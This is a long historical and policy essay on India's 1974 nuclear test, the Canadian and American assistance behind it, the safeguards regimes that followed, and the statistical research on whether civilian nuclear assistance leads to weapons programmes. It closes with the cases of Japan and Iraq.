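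In August 1972, US intelligence agencies thought the odds were "roughly even" that India had decided to test a nuclear device, and that it could produce one within a year at most. An interagency study of how to respond reached Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, in September and went no further.

After the test, the intelligence agencies reviewed why they had failed to give warning. They found that analysis of India's programme had declined during the previous 20 months because policymakers treated it as a low priority. Each agency had assumed that another was looking for hard evidence of India's intentions. Analysts had not asked specialists to examine satellite photographs that the agencies had specifically ordered. The reviewers thought the evidence available in 1972 had justified odds of 60 to 40 that India would test. An American scientist stationed in Bombay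 had suspected in 1973 that India would test, when Indian laboratories kept him away from key people and buildings.

Better intelligence might have given the two governments time to threaten a cut-off, but it would not have settled whether India was breaking its word, because India had already told them its position on that question.

### Whether India broke its promise

India's legal argument started from the phrase "peaceful purposes", which the 1956 agreements left undefined. American officials recorded that Indian representatives saw no violation in using nuclear explosives to build canals or reservoirs. The United States had run the Plowshare programme for such uses, and Article V of the NPT treated them as potentially beneficial. India had declined to accept the treaty's ban on making nuclear explosives.

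The suppliers answered that the device was the same whatever its owner intended to do with it. This is physically true, but it does not settle what India promised in 1956. One party to a contract cannot normally change its meaning by sending the other a note 14 years later. In its note, the United States also appealed to the NPT, which did not bind India. State Department lawyers advised, in another annex to the 1972 briefing, that US duties under the treaty could not alter American obligations to India under the two countries' atomic agreements. After the notes of 1970 and 1971, India could not say that it had misunderstood its suppliers, and it never did.

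Assessments of India's conduct differ accordingly. Rubinoff writes that India had broken no agreement with Canada. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) says India "cheated on its commitments". In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent from the US embassy in New Delhi on the day of the test, Schneider (1974) noted that India disagreed with the American interpretation. He also reviewed what Indian officials had said publicly, which was mostly that they were studying the subject, and found "no dissimulation".

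India's argument depended on the explosion having a peaceful purpose. The 1956 wording left room for a real excavation experiment, but testing a weapon design would break the promise even on India's own reading. No tunnel or canal followed the test. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that India now admits it was testing a weapon design.

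### What the government wanted from the test

A scientist's later description of the device does not establish what the government wanted from it. Historians have variously proposed that India planned an arsenal from the beginning, that it wanted to keep the option open, or that ambitious scientists and domestic politics drove the decision. They have few records of Gandhi's thinking, and Ramanna said the planners avoided putting decisions on paper.

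The case for an early weapons plan rests mainly on what Bhabha did and said. He resisted inspection of CIRUS, built a reprocessing plant before India had any power reactors that might use the plutonium, and publicly discussed how fast he could make a bomb. Nehru, his patron, acknowledged in 1947 that atomic energy could serve war or peace, and wanted India to develop it fully. But in 1957 he promised that India would never use it for evil purposes, whatever the circumstances.

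The military evidence counts against a settled plan to build an arsenal. Joshi (2015), in *The Imagined Arsenal*, used the papers of two of Gandhi's closest advisers and found no work alongside the device on a bomber or missile to carry a nuclear weapon. In 1973 and 1974, Indian planners did not regard a Chinese invasion or nuclear attack as a realistic danger. After the test, the finance ministry wanted to count the device as a deterrent, but the defence ministry objected that there was no programme to turn it into a weapon. If Gandhi had intended to build an arsenal at once, she would probably have told the armed forces.

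Perkovich emphasises the scientists, who he thinks worked without a government strategy in the late 1960s. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* challenges this with a note from about 1968 by P. N. Haksar, Gandhi's secretary, which shows that officials were worried about China's repeated nuclear tests. In a classified assessment from April 1970, which Joshi quotes elsewhere, officials in the prime minister's office also warned that Pakistan would think an Indian bomb was aimed solely at it.

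Domestic politics probably helps explain the timing of the test. The US embassy thought that Gandhi's government wanted to lift the public mood in a bad economic year and show that India deserved to be taken seriously. Those pressures cannot explain why Shastri had authorised the programme ten years earlier, or why India already had the plutonium.

The evidence best fits the view that successive governments deliberately kept the option of building nuclear weapons open. In *Ploughshares and Swords*, Sarkar (2022) argues that India's nuclear leaders wanted "freedom of action". They bought technology from many countries and chose equipment that could serve both development and defence, and the ambiguity helped them against foreign regulators and critics at home. This hedging went as far as the 1974 explosion, but India did not take a basic decision to produce nuclear weapons until the 1980s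 and did not test again until 1998.

Gandhi wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to assure him that India's aims were peaceful. Bhutto replied that capabilities mattered as well as intentions, Dawn reported in June 1974. He had already started Pakistan's weapons programme in early 1972, after India defeated the country in the war of 1971.

### What India could have done alone

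The plutonium in the 1974 device came from a Canadian reactor that used American heavy water, but that does not show how long India would have needed without either. Canada's diplomats doubted that refusing help in 1960 would have stopped the project. They expected India to finish the reactor by itself and load it entirely with Indian fuel. They feared it would then work badly and embarrass Canada, which was one reason they accepted such weak terms.

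By 1960, however, Canada had already supplied the design and much of the equipment. The value of that assistance depends on what India would have done without Canada's 1955 offer. The best comparison is Dhruva, a larger research reactor that Indian engineers modelled on CIRUS and started in 1985, 25 years after the original. India might have built its own reactor sooner if it had needed the plutonium, but its engineers would have had no CIRUS to copy and no staff with years of experience running it.

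Heavy water, which Foreign Policy (1986) calls essential to the 1974 device, was another obstacle. India's first heavy-water plant opened at Nangal in 1962 and was designed to produce about 14 tonnes a year, enough to fill CIRUS within about two years, but India's power reactors needed heavy water too. According to a 1971 British diplomatic letter summarised in Nonpro Archive's *Page 27 from FCO 66324* (2023), India aimed to make all its own heavy water but still depended on Canada and the United States.

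India might also have found another supplier. It had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with France in 1951, and the Canadian cabinet worried about Soviet competition. A later supplier would probably have demanded stricter safeguards, which were becoming normal by the early 1960s. The Soviet Union sold India only safeguarded technology.

Canada got better terms for its next project, the Rajasthan power station, which it agreed to supply in 1963, and the IAEA later took over the safeguards there. American lawyers reasoned in 1972 that any plutonium for an Indian device would probably come from CIRUS, because inspectors were watching the reactors at Rajasthan and Tarapur. India had promised peaceful use at all three sites, and it took the plutonium for its 1974 test from CIRUS, the only one without inspectors.

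India could very probably have built a device eventually without the assistance, since it had uranium, capable physicists and a government willing to pay. The assistance may have saved it ten years or more. That estimate is rough, but even a few years mattered, because if India had still lacked plutonium in the late 1970s, it would have been seeking equipment under much stricter rules, which its own test did much to create.

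### Ottawa and Washington

Canada immediately suspended nuclear cooperation. It also suspended all aid except food and fertiliser, and an agreement to roll over India's debt. Foreign minister Mitchell Sharp said trust between the two countries was gone. The cabinet was angry partly because Trudeau had personally written to Gandhi, and partly because the reactor was obviously Canadian.

Even so, Canada spent the next two years looking for a way to resume nuclear cooperation with India. Its negotiators reached a draft agreement, which Trudeau supported. Allan MacEachen, Sharp's successor, led the opposition to it in cabinet, although his own department had produced it. Canada formally ended the cooperation in May 1976, according to CCNR, a Canadian group that campaigns against nuclear power. The Soviet Union had meanwhile replaced some of the Canadian supplies.

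The US government's reaction was milder, though its lawyers had prepared the stronger legal case. They had concluded in 1972 that using plutonium from a US-assisted reactor would allow the United States to charge India with a breach. They had also assessed the only serious penalty available, which was to stop supplying enriched uranium to the Tarapur power plant. This would eventually deprive India of up to 400 megawatts of electricity, but India might then refuse to pay the $15 million it owed for fuel and the $73 million it owed on the loan for the plant.

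Sisco's briefing also warned that a weak response would encourage other countries that were close to a bomb, while a harsh one would leave the United States with no influence over what India did next. He leaned towards a public statement of displeasure and an end to cooperation that might directly help India build or deliver a weapon. The US government did even less. Nixon and Kissinger cared little about the NPT, and relations with India had been bad since the two men sided with Pakistan in 1971.

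The American contribution was also easier to overlook. *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, a later critique of US policy, charges that the US government covered up its role in the reactor and that Congress was furious when it found out. Officials knew about the heavy water from the start. Schneider cabled Washington on the day of the explosion to remind it of the 1956 promise, and the State Department's intelligence bureau told Kissinger the same day how both suppliers had inadvertently helped. The United States could not easily accuse India of breaking the contract without admitting that it had sold the heavy water.

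### New conditions for every customer

The two governments differed less over what to do about other countries. Five days after the test, Kissinger ordered a review of US policy on the NPT. In 1969 Nixon had said there should be no "arm twisting" to make others join. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) shows that Kissinger had secretly told Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify the treaty, so that China would remain unsure of Japan's intentions. After India's test, he reversed that advice.

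Canada went further and made new nuclear sales conditional on ratifying the NPT. O'Mahoney credits Canada's threats to withhold reactors with bringing South Korea into the treaty in 1975, and finds that Canadian and American pressure also influenced Italy. Japan ratified in 1976, after the United States had encouraged it to worry about its fuel supply. Each country had other reasons to ratify, but India's test made suppliers more willing to use civilian trade to bring others into the treaty, which India had not joined.

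Suppliers also had to stop their customers from playing them off against each other. In 1975 seven of them, including the Soviet Union and France, which was then outside the NPT, began meeting in London. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the IAEA published their guidelines in 1978. Buyers of listed nuclear items had to accept safeguards on them, protect them against theft and promise not to use them for any nuclear explosive device. Members agreed to be cautious about selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

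The ban on explosive use removed the ambiguity of 1956, since a buyer could no longer argue that an explosion was peaceful. But the guidelines are voluntary, and each government applies them through its own export laws. Under them, a country could also still do as India had shown and accept inspectors at an imported power station while running its own uninspected reactor nearby, with staff who had gained their experience at the power station.

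The US Congress tried to close this gap with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The Act required non-nuclear-weapon states, a category that in US law includes India, to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities before they could buy US reactors or fuel. Existing customers had about two years to comply. The Act also required the United States to stop nuclear exports to any such state that exploded a nuclear device in future, unless the president waived this requirement.

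This conflicted with the United States' 1963 agreement to supply all of Tarapur's enriched uranium for 25 years, because India refused to place its other facilities under safeguards. President Carter approved two last fuel shipments in 1980, and the Senate came within two votes of blocking them. France took over the supply in 1982. India could complain, with some justification, that the United States was now the one changing an agreement after signing it.

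Other exporters were slow to adopt the American rule, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group did so only in 1992. After that, a country outside the NPT could buy from the group's members only if it accepted the same comprehensive inspection as the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states, with narrow exceptions such as urgent safety needs and older contracts. To qualify, India would have had to give up its unsafeguarded military plants.

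### The exemption of 2008

India carried out five more nuclear tests in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear power. In 2005 President George W. Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, agreed to resume civil nuclear trade. Congress changed US law in 2006 to permit the trade, and on 6 September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement that recipients have safeguards on all their nuclear facilities.

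In return, India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, including 14 of the 22 power reactors it had running or under construction. It agreed to continue its moratorium on testing and not to spread enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it. It did not join the NPT or stop making plutonium for weapons.

Supporters of the deal argued that 34 years of isolation had not disarmed India, that some inspection was better than none, and that India had not sold weapons technology to others. They had a point, since nobody had a realistic plan to persuade India to give up its arsenal. But the exemption removed a strong incentive to accept full safeguards. Brazil, Argentina and South Africa had given up any claim to nuclear explosives and opened every nuclear plant to inspectors, and India now had access to much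 the same trade without doing either.

CIRUS became an issue in the negotiations. Canada publicly cited the peaceful-use condition, and Dawn noted that the reactor had by then produced much of India's weapons plutonium. *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* warned that the deal might let India turn a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes into a declared military one. India shut CIRUS down in 2010 and never placed it under IAEA safeguards. Dhruva is still not under safeguards, and Global Security Review estimates that it produces 20 to 25 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* estimates India's arsenal at about 170 warheads.

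Canada signed a new nuclear cooperation agreement with India in June 2010, and it now supplies uranium only for reactors under safeguards. Inspectors can check that Canadian uranium stays in those reactors. But every tonne India imports for its power stations frees a tonne of its own uranium, which it may use in Dhruva.

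## Whether civilian assistance makes weapons more likely

Canada's reactor probably saved India years of work on a bomb, but suppliers have also helped dozens of countries that never built one. Political scientists have tested whether civilian assistance generally makes weapons more likely by comparing countries that received help with countries that did not, over most of the period since 1945. Some find a strong effect and others almost none.

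Civilian assistance and weapons could be linked in several ways. Assistance might make a bomb feasible for a government that already wants one, by providing plants, trained staff and an innocent explanation for both. It might make a government want a bomb, because the remaining cost looks small or because a new atomic energy agency lobbies for a bigger role. Or it might have no effect, and the link might exist only because governments that already want a bomb are the keenest to get assistance. Refusing to export will prevent some bombs if assistance provides the means or the motive, but if it has no effect, the customer will mostly turn to another supplier.

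Researchers can't assign reactors to countries at random, so they have to separate these explanations using historical records. They disagree partly because they count different things as assistance.

### Cooperation agreements

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used the broadest definition of civilian assistance. He collected more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to build a bomb.

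The link was especially strong for countries that faced security threats. Fuhrmann argues that assistance tempts governments to seek weapons, and that a government with a dangerous neighbour has more reason to do so. Denmark and Pakistan both signed nuclear agreements, but only Pakistan had fought several wars with a larger neighbour.

He found the effect even for help that suppliers regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing research and power reactors. He concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof", and that the United States and other suppliers should reconsider how willingly they provide it. In his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*, he separated the agreements by type and found that nuclear power agreements were also associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons.

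However, signing an agreement does not guarantee that a country receives help. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data, including Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand, signed agreements on nuclear power but had not begun building a power reactor by 2003. Some of these countries may have received training or a research reactor instead. But if agreements can predict a weapons programme when no power station follows, they may reflect a government's interest in nuclear technology as well as the help it received.

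Suppliers also choose which countries to help, and this could bias the comparison in either direction. In separate work on the same agreements, Fuhrmann argues that countries give civilian nuclear help to strengthen their allies, to befriend countries that share their enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. A country with an enemy has a reason to want a bomb whether or not anyone supplies a reactor, while an ally of a nuclear power has less need of one. Researchers can adjust for alliances and military disputes, which leave public records, but not for a leader's private wish for a bomb.

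Fuhrmann's two main case studies, India and Pakistan, are also limited because neither country ever joined the NPT. They show what can happen under bilateral supply agreements, but not what happens when a treaty member with safeguards on all its nuclear material exercises its peaceful-use right.

The following summer, the same journal published responses to the article from four scholars, with a reply by Fuhrmann (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*). One of the four, Matthew Kroenig, had just published a study that excludes most of the assistance Fuhrmann counts.

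### Help with enrichment, reprocessing and bombs

Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) looks only at "sensitive" assistance, defined as helping a country design or build a weapon, supplying it with significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or helping it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could make such material. Research and power reactors, scientific exchanges, uranium mining and fuel services do not count. By this definition, 12 countries had received sensitive assistance by 2000: China, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Taiwan, Iraq, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea.

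Some of these transfers were not civilian. France built Israel a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a bomb design in the 1980s, and its technicians stayed until the enrichment plant it had provided was fully working. But the list also includes Japan's French-assisted reprocessing plant and the enrichment and reprocessing technology that West Germany sold Brazil. Both buyers justified these purchases as part of a power programme.

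Kroenig followed 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and estimated how likely a country without nuclear weapons was to acquire them in a given year. He adjusted for wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries, alliances, type of government and foreign trade. Sensitive assistance multiplied the yearly risk by about eight. If a country's yearly risk without such assistance were one in a thousand, the assistance would raise its chance of getting a bomb within 20 years from about 2 percent to about 15 percent.

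He then repeated the analysis for only the 18 countries that had pursued weapons at some point, and assistance still multiplied the risk by more than four. This is the study's best evidence that such help makes a bomb feasible, because every country in the smaller group already wanted one. The drop from eight to four suggests, but does not prove, that the larger figure partly reflects which countries asked for help.

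These multiples look more precise than they are. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons during the period, and only three of them, Israel, China and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. The main model has nine explanatory variables, as many as there are countries that acquired weapons. Its standard error implies that the true multiple could plausibly be from about two to 28. Kroenig removed China, Israel and Pakistan in turn and found that his conclusion held each time, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. Removing all three together would have left no recipient of assistance in the data that acquired a bomb.

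To make fairer comparisons, he also matched country-years with assistance to similar ones without it. This made the estimated effect larger, an increase in risk of more than 1,200 percent. But he could match only on measured characteristics, such as income and rivalry, so two countries could look the same even if one government had secretly decided to build a bomb and then sought a supplier.

There are so few positive cases that a handful of judgements about single countries can noticeably change the results. For example, he uses Egypt to illustrate a government that wanted a bomb but could not find a supplier, since both the Soviet Union and China refused. Yet his own table lists Egypt as receiving French help with reprocessing from 1980.

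Suppliers had their own reasons for giving assistance, which partly answers the worry about selection. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* finds that the supplier's strategic position best explains who gives sensitive assistance. States tend to help countries that share an enemy with them and that they could not easily dominate. The Soviet Union provided parts for China's enrichment and reprocessing plants in the late 1950s partly because it feared an American attack on the Chinese mainland. A country's ambition was therefore not enough to get it a plant. But a country that shares its supplier's enemy also has a good reason to want a bomb, so the supplier's motives and the recipient's are not independent.

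### The IAEA's technical help

The IAEA also gives its members technical aid directly. According to Miller, Brown and Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that states receiving such aid on the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

This finding is awkward for the IAEA, which must promote nuclear technology without helping anyone towards a bomb. However, governments apply for particular projects, and a government considering a bomb has more reason than most to ask for help with uranium or fuel. The aid could therefore reflect an existing interest in weapons rather than create one. Refusing it might slow such a programme slightly, but the IAEA would also lose an early sign of what the government was doing.

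### Reactors and the start of weapons programmes

Power reactors make up the largest part of civilian nuclear trade, and the debate about spreading nuclear energy is mostly about them. Miller therefore set aside agreements and research reactors. He counted a country as having a nuclear energy programme only if it was operating or building a power reactor. By that definition, 28 countries had an energy programme between 1945 and 2009 and never took serious steps towards a weapon. Several of them, including Japan, Finland and both Germanys, had dangerous neighbours.

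Seventeen countries pursued weapons after the first power reactor opened in 1954, but the energy programme came first in only five: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina had a power reactor running beforehand, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. Iran had started building a power station at Bushehr in 1975 but had suspended work by the time its weapons effort began. South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan began building power reactors after starting their weapons programmes. A study that only checked which countries had both would count these three countries as evidence that reactors cause weapons programmes.

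To avoid this mistake, Miller checked whether a country with a power reactor in one year started a weapons programme in the next. The table shows his results for 1954 to 2000. Each country counts once for each year it appears in the data, and the number of new programmes is calculated from his percentages.

| Situation | Country-years | New weapons programmes | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
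| None operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |

Nuclear energy looks slightly protective if only operating reactors are counted. Including reactors under construction adds three cases, which are enough to make it look risky, with a yearly rate more than twice as high.

Neither comparison rules out a large effect. For the broader definition, a standard 95 percent interval calculated from the raw counts runs from about 0.8 to 8 times the comparison group's odds of starting a programme. For operating reactors, it runs from about 0.1 to 5 times.

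Countries with reactors are also richer and more industrialised, and Miller adjusted for this. He estimated nine models, using three measures of nuclear energy and different sets of controls. In seven, countries with more nuclear energy were less likely to start a weapons programme, but none of the nine estimates was clearly different from zero. Among the models that include wealth and industry, the one least favourable to his argument found that a country with an energy programme had 40 percent higher odds of starting a weapons programme in a given year. A substantial industrial base multiplied the odds by about seven.

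He deliberately left cooperation agreements, nuclear expertise and NPT membership out of these models. If reactors lead to weapons by producing experts, a comparison between countries with the same number of experts would hide the effect. When he added NPT membership and measures of nuclear capability as a check, the results were much the same. They also held when he looked only at the years after 1968.

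Miller acknowledges that any effect is hard to detect when the events are so rare, but argues that a strong one should have produced large positive estimates, which mostly did not appear. This is persuasive evidence against the claim that power reactors are a common route to a bomb, but weaker evidence that they have no effect, since a 40 percent increase in the odds would matter and could easily go undetected in his data.

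Reactors might still help a country finish a weapon once it has started. Of the weapons programmes Miller counts since 1954, four of the nine in countries with nuclear energy succeeded, as did three of the eight in countries without it, a negligible difference. North Korea is in the second group because it kept its early reactors secret and had no working nuclear power station, although foreign companies briefly worked on building one there. That classification is debatable, and changing it makes the difference substantial, with success rates of 50 percent in countries with nuclear energy and under 30 percent in the others.

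### Why a reactor might hold a country back

If energy programmes provide skills and materials, something must offset that help for the overall effect to be close to zero. Miller argues that this happens because a visible energy programme draws attention and gives other governments something to threaten.

He tested the first part with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. US agencies underestimated the weapons programme in about 15 percent of assessments of countries with power reactors, and in more than half of those of countries without them. They overestimated it in 48 percent of assessments where there were reactors and 15 percent where there were none. They were right roughly a third of the time in both groups, so reactors seem to have made American analysts more suspicious without making them much more accurate.

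Suspicion may be enough for prevention. Countries with reactors faced American sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which they pursued weapons, compared with 9 percent for those without reactors. The sample of intelligence assessments could be misleading, though, because officials decide which ones to declassify and may withhold the embarrassing ones.

Stopping a country from buying reactors carries the opposite risk, because it may encourage the country to take a route that is harder to see. Iraq is a good example. In 1983 the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme there, and thought that getting a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on buying a large reactor from abroad. Iraq instead worked secretly on enrichment, and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the effort. Israel and North Korea also built their plutonium facilities without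 a power programme.

Dependence on foreign fuel gives suppliers leverage. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for light-water reactors, and 11 of those belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Sweden set up its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb, intending to get plutonium as a by-product of electricity. Its first reactors needed American heavy water, supplied under an agreement whose spirit ruled out military use. By 1963 Swedish officials had worked out that light-water reactors would be cheaper, but these needed enriched uranium from the United States, which would come with inspections. The civilian programme, which had started as a cover for the military option, became one of Sweden's reasons for dropping it.

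Taiwan and South Korea had already started weapons programmes when they began building nuclear power stations in the 1970s. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials said they had to accept American demands, because reactors would soon produce half the island's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Canada and the United States threatened South Korea's supply of reactors. Both programmes ended in the late 1970s. Miller admits that these are easy cases, since Sweden was friendly to the United States and the other two relied on it for protection. The threat of losing American military support may have mattered more than the threat of losing fuel.

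Four countries acquired weapons despite having an energy programme: France, South Africa, India and Pakistan. France faced no American sanctions. South African leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb. The United States punished India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived the penalties when it wanted their cooperation on other matters. In all but France, the energy programme also helped the government justify the plants that later made weapon material. If suppliers are unwilling to use their leverage, a reactor helps a country that wants weapons and does not restrain it.

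Miller's finding is therefore partly a result of past policy and could change. In early 2017, American companies had won export sales for only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide, and Russia dominated the market. Russia and China belong to the NPT and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but they may not enforce the rules as the United States did. Miller thinks the United States could still use other leverage, such as access to its banks, to influence buyers and rival sellers.

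His results could also reflect selection. Suppliers might have refused reactors to the countries most likely to misuse them, leaving only safer customers in the data. He found one clear case where refusal succeeded, in Libya, which had already begun a weapons programme. Countries with reactors may also have been easier to pressure. They were more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally, but they were less open to trade and less likely to receive American aid, which suggests they were harder to pressure. An alliance can also make a bomb unnecessary, and no statistical adjustment fully separates that effect from the ally's influence.

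### Ten countries out of thirty-one

Fuhrmann and Tkach's dataset on latent nuclear capability lists 31 countries as having had an enrichment or reprocessing facility by 2012. Ten of them built nuclear weapons: the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT, plus India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. The other 21 did not, so people who think civilian technology is dangerous and people who think it is safe can both cite the dataset.

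About a third of the countries with such a facility built a bomb, and none of the others did. This comparison does not by itself support the pessimistic view, because a bomb requires fissile material, and a country that makes its own must have one of these plants. The result would be the same even if no civilian plant had ever led a country to seek weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, built their first plants for weapons, so their cases are not evidence of what happens when a country builds one to fuel power stations.

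The two-thirds that stopped short of building weapons include countries that tried and failed, such as Iraq and Libya, and others that gave up under pressure, such as Taiwan and South Korea, so the figure offers only limited reassurance. A country that had not built weapons by 2012 might also still do so. Miller notes that 15 of the 21 had nuclear energy programmes, and argues that intelligence and the threat of sanctions kept several of them from going further. On that view, the 21 cases are evidence that governments can contain the danger, but not that the plants are harmless.

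The ratio doesn't measure the danger of a civilian plant because it doesn't show how many of these countries would have built weapons without one. A better comparison would start when each country decided to build its plant, record what the country said and knew about the plant's purpose, and also follow similar countries that decided not to build one. Very few countries would qualify for either group.

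### Whether membership of the treaty helps

Even if assistance makes some countries more likely to seek a bomb, the peaceful-use right could reduce the number of nuclear powers by giving others a reason to join the NPT. In a 2007 study, Jo and Gartzke found that members were less likely to start weapons programmes, but they did not find that the treaty had reduced proliferation worldwide.

Selection is an even more serious problem here, because a government that does not want a bomb loses little by promising not to build one. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for differences between countries that join the NPT and those that do not, and still found that ratification was associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing weapons. This makes it harder to argue that the treaty only attracts countries that would not have pursued weapons anyway.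 But as with the studies of assistance, the adjustment can only account for differences that researchers can measure.

China, Israel and Pakistan, the three recipients of assistance in Kroenig's data that had acquired weapons by 2000, were all outside the NPT when they did so. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan, the four countries in Miller's data that acquired weapons alongside an energy programme, were also outside the treaty at the time. Only North Korea has built a bomb after joining as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and it did so without a working nuclear power station.

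This record supports the treaty's combination of peaceful use with safeguards on all of a country's nuclear material, but less strongly than it may seem, because governments set on getting a bomb had good reason not to join, and several members, including Iraq and Libya, secretly pursued weapons after joining. The most alarming figures in this research come largely from transfers outside the treaty, so they cannot simply be applied to Article IV.

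None of this measures the effect of Article IV itself, which would require an estimate of how many countries would have refused to join a treaty without a peaceful-use right. If the right brought in several countries that would otherwise have kept the option of building weapons, it could have done more good than the assistance did harm. If they would have joined anyway, for assurance that their neighbours would not build weapons, the right brought less benefit to weigh against the risk. Wulf's argument that states wanted this assurance for its own sake points towards the second possibility, but the amendments that several governments proposed in the 1960s show that they also cared about nuclear energy.

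### Plants, reactors and training

The results conflict less if we separate the kinds of assistance. Researchers largely agree about enrichment and reprocessing. Kroenig finds that help with these technologies greatly raises the risk of a bomb. Miller treats them as the most worrying part of an energy programme and credits the United States with blocking, or tightening safeguards on, planned sales to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. Such plants shorten the path to a bomb for a government that wants one, as we would expect from the physics even without the statistics.

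Fuhrmann and Miller disagree about power reactors, though less than their titles suggest. The agreements Fuhrmann studies often cover training, research equipment and power stations that nobody built, whereas Miller's measure starts when construction begins. Miller suggests that broad nuclear cooperation may raise the risk while a working energy industry does not, because cancelling a cooperation agreement hurts a country little and losing its electricity hurts it a great deal. This would explain both results, but neither study tests it directly.

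Their advice to suppliers differs more sharply. Fuhrmann wants them to be more reluctant to assist civilian programmes at all. Miller wants the United States to sell more reactors, without insisting that buyers publicly promise to give up enrichment and reprocessing, as the United Arab Emirates did. He worries that customers will turn to Russia instead, and thinks private pressure can keep them from building enrichment or reprocessing plants. The case for selling reactors and imported fuel is reasonably good, but the case for dropping the promise is weaker because it relies on the United States noticing a later change of plan and being willing to punish a valued customer, which it failed to do with India and Pakistan.

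Training is the hardest kind of assistance to assess. Fuhrmann finds it raises the risk, but a country's supply of nuclear engineers usually grows along with its industry, universities and interest in reactors. Miller thinks testing whether nuclear knowledge in general leads to weapons would be close to circular, because every weapons programme needs such knowledge. A more useful study would follow the people who were trained and record how many later worked on weapons, when they started, and whether their governments could have replaced them.

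## Treaty members that built capability: Iran, North Korea and withdrawal

A member of the NPT can move closer to a weapon in three ways. It can build enrichment or reprocessing plants openly, under inspection, as Japan has. It can work in secret while inspectors visit its declared sites, as Iraq did before 1991. Or it can leave the treaty under Article X and keep what it has built, as North Korea did in 2003. Iran has built plants both openly and in secret, and its politicians are now debating whether to leave the treaty.

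### Japan's plutonium

At the end of 2024 Japan owned about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, or some 5,500 significant quantities. Most of it was in Britain and France, which had reprocessed Japanese spent fuel, but the 8.6 tonnes in Japan still amounted to more than a thousand significant quantities. No other non-nuclear-weapon state has nearly as much.

Japan's government has always said that the plutonium is for electricity. It planned to reduce the country's dependence on imported energy by using the plutonium in fast-breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume. The breeders never became commercial and few of Japan's ordinary reactors run on plutonium fuel, so the country accumulated more plutonium than it needed. Some officials also valued the ability to make nuclear weapons. A 1969 foreign ministry paper advised that Japan should not acquire them for the time being, but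 should always keep the economic and technical potential to make them.

In 1977 the Carter administration objected when Japan was about to open its first reprocessing plant, at Tokai. Under a compromise, Japan mixed the plutonium with uranium instead of storing it pure. This added little delay, since a state could turn either form into weapon parts within weeks.

Japan gives inspectors full access. It brought an Additional Protocol into force in 1999, and in 2004 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. Even so, its plutonium accounts do not balance exactly. In 2003 the government announced a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium at Tokai, about 25 significant quantities, built up over 25 years. It soon reduced the figure to 59 kg, after allowing for plutonium that had gone into the waste or decayed. Japan designed its much larger plant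 at Rokkasho to separate about 8 tonnes a year. A 1 percent measurement error there would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities.

Japan is good evidence that a country can fully exercise its peaceful-use right for decades without building a bomb. Inspection explains only part of this restraint, because Japan also has an American security guarantee, a public strongly opposed to nuclear weapons and an electricity industry that depends on foreign uranium. If those conditions changed, inspectors could give at most a few weeks' warning.

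### Iraq's hidden work and North Korea's first declaration

Iraq, a treaty member since 1969, hid its weapons work beside its civilian nuclear programme. About twice a year, inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared uranium in place, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings there and at other sites. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to make a bomb from the highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors. The Gulf War stopped both projects. The civilian programme had provided staff, cover and some bomb material, but the plan also depended on secrecy and on inspectors who, in practice, checked only what a country declared. The IAEA's main remedy was the model Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries can choose whether to accept a protocol, and those that do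 must also report their uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can then visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already on the site.

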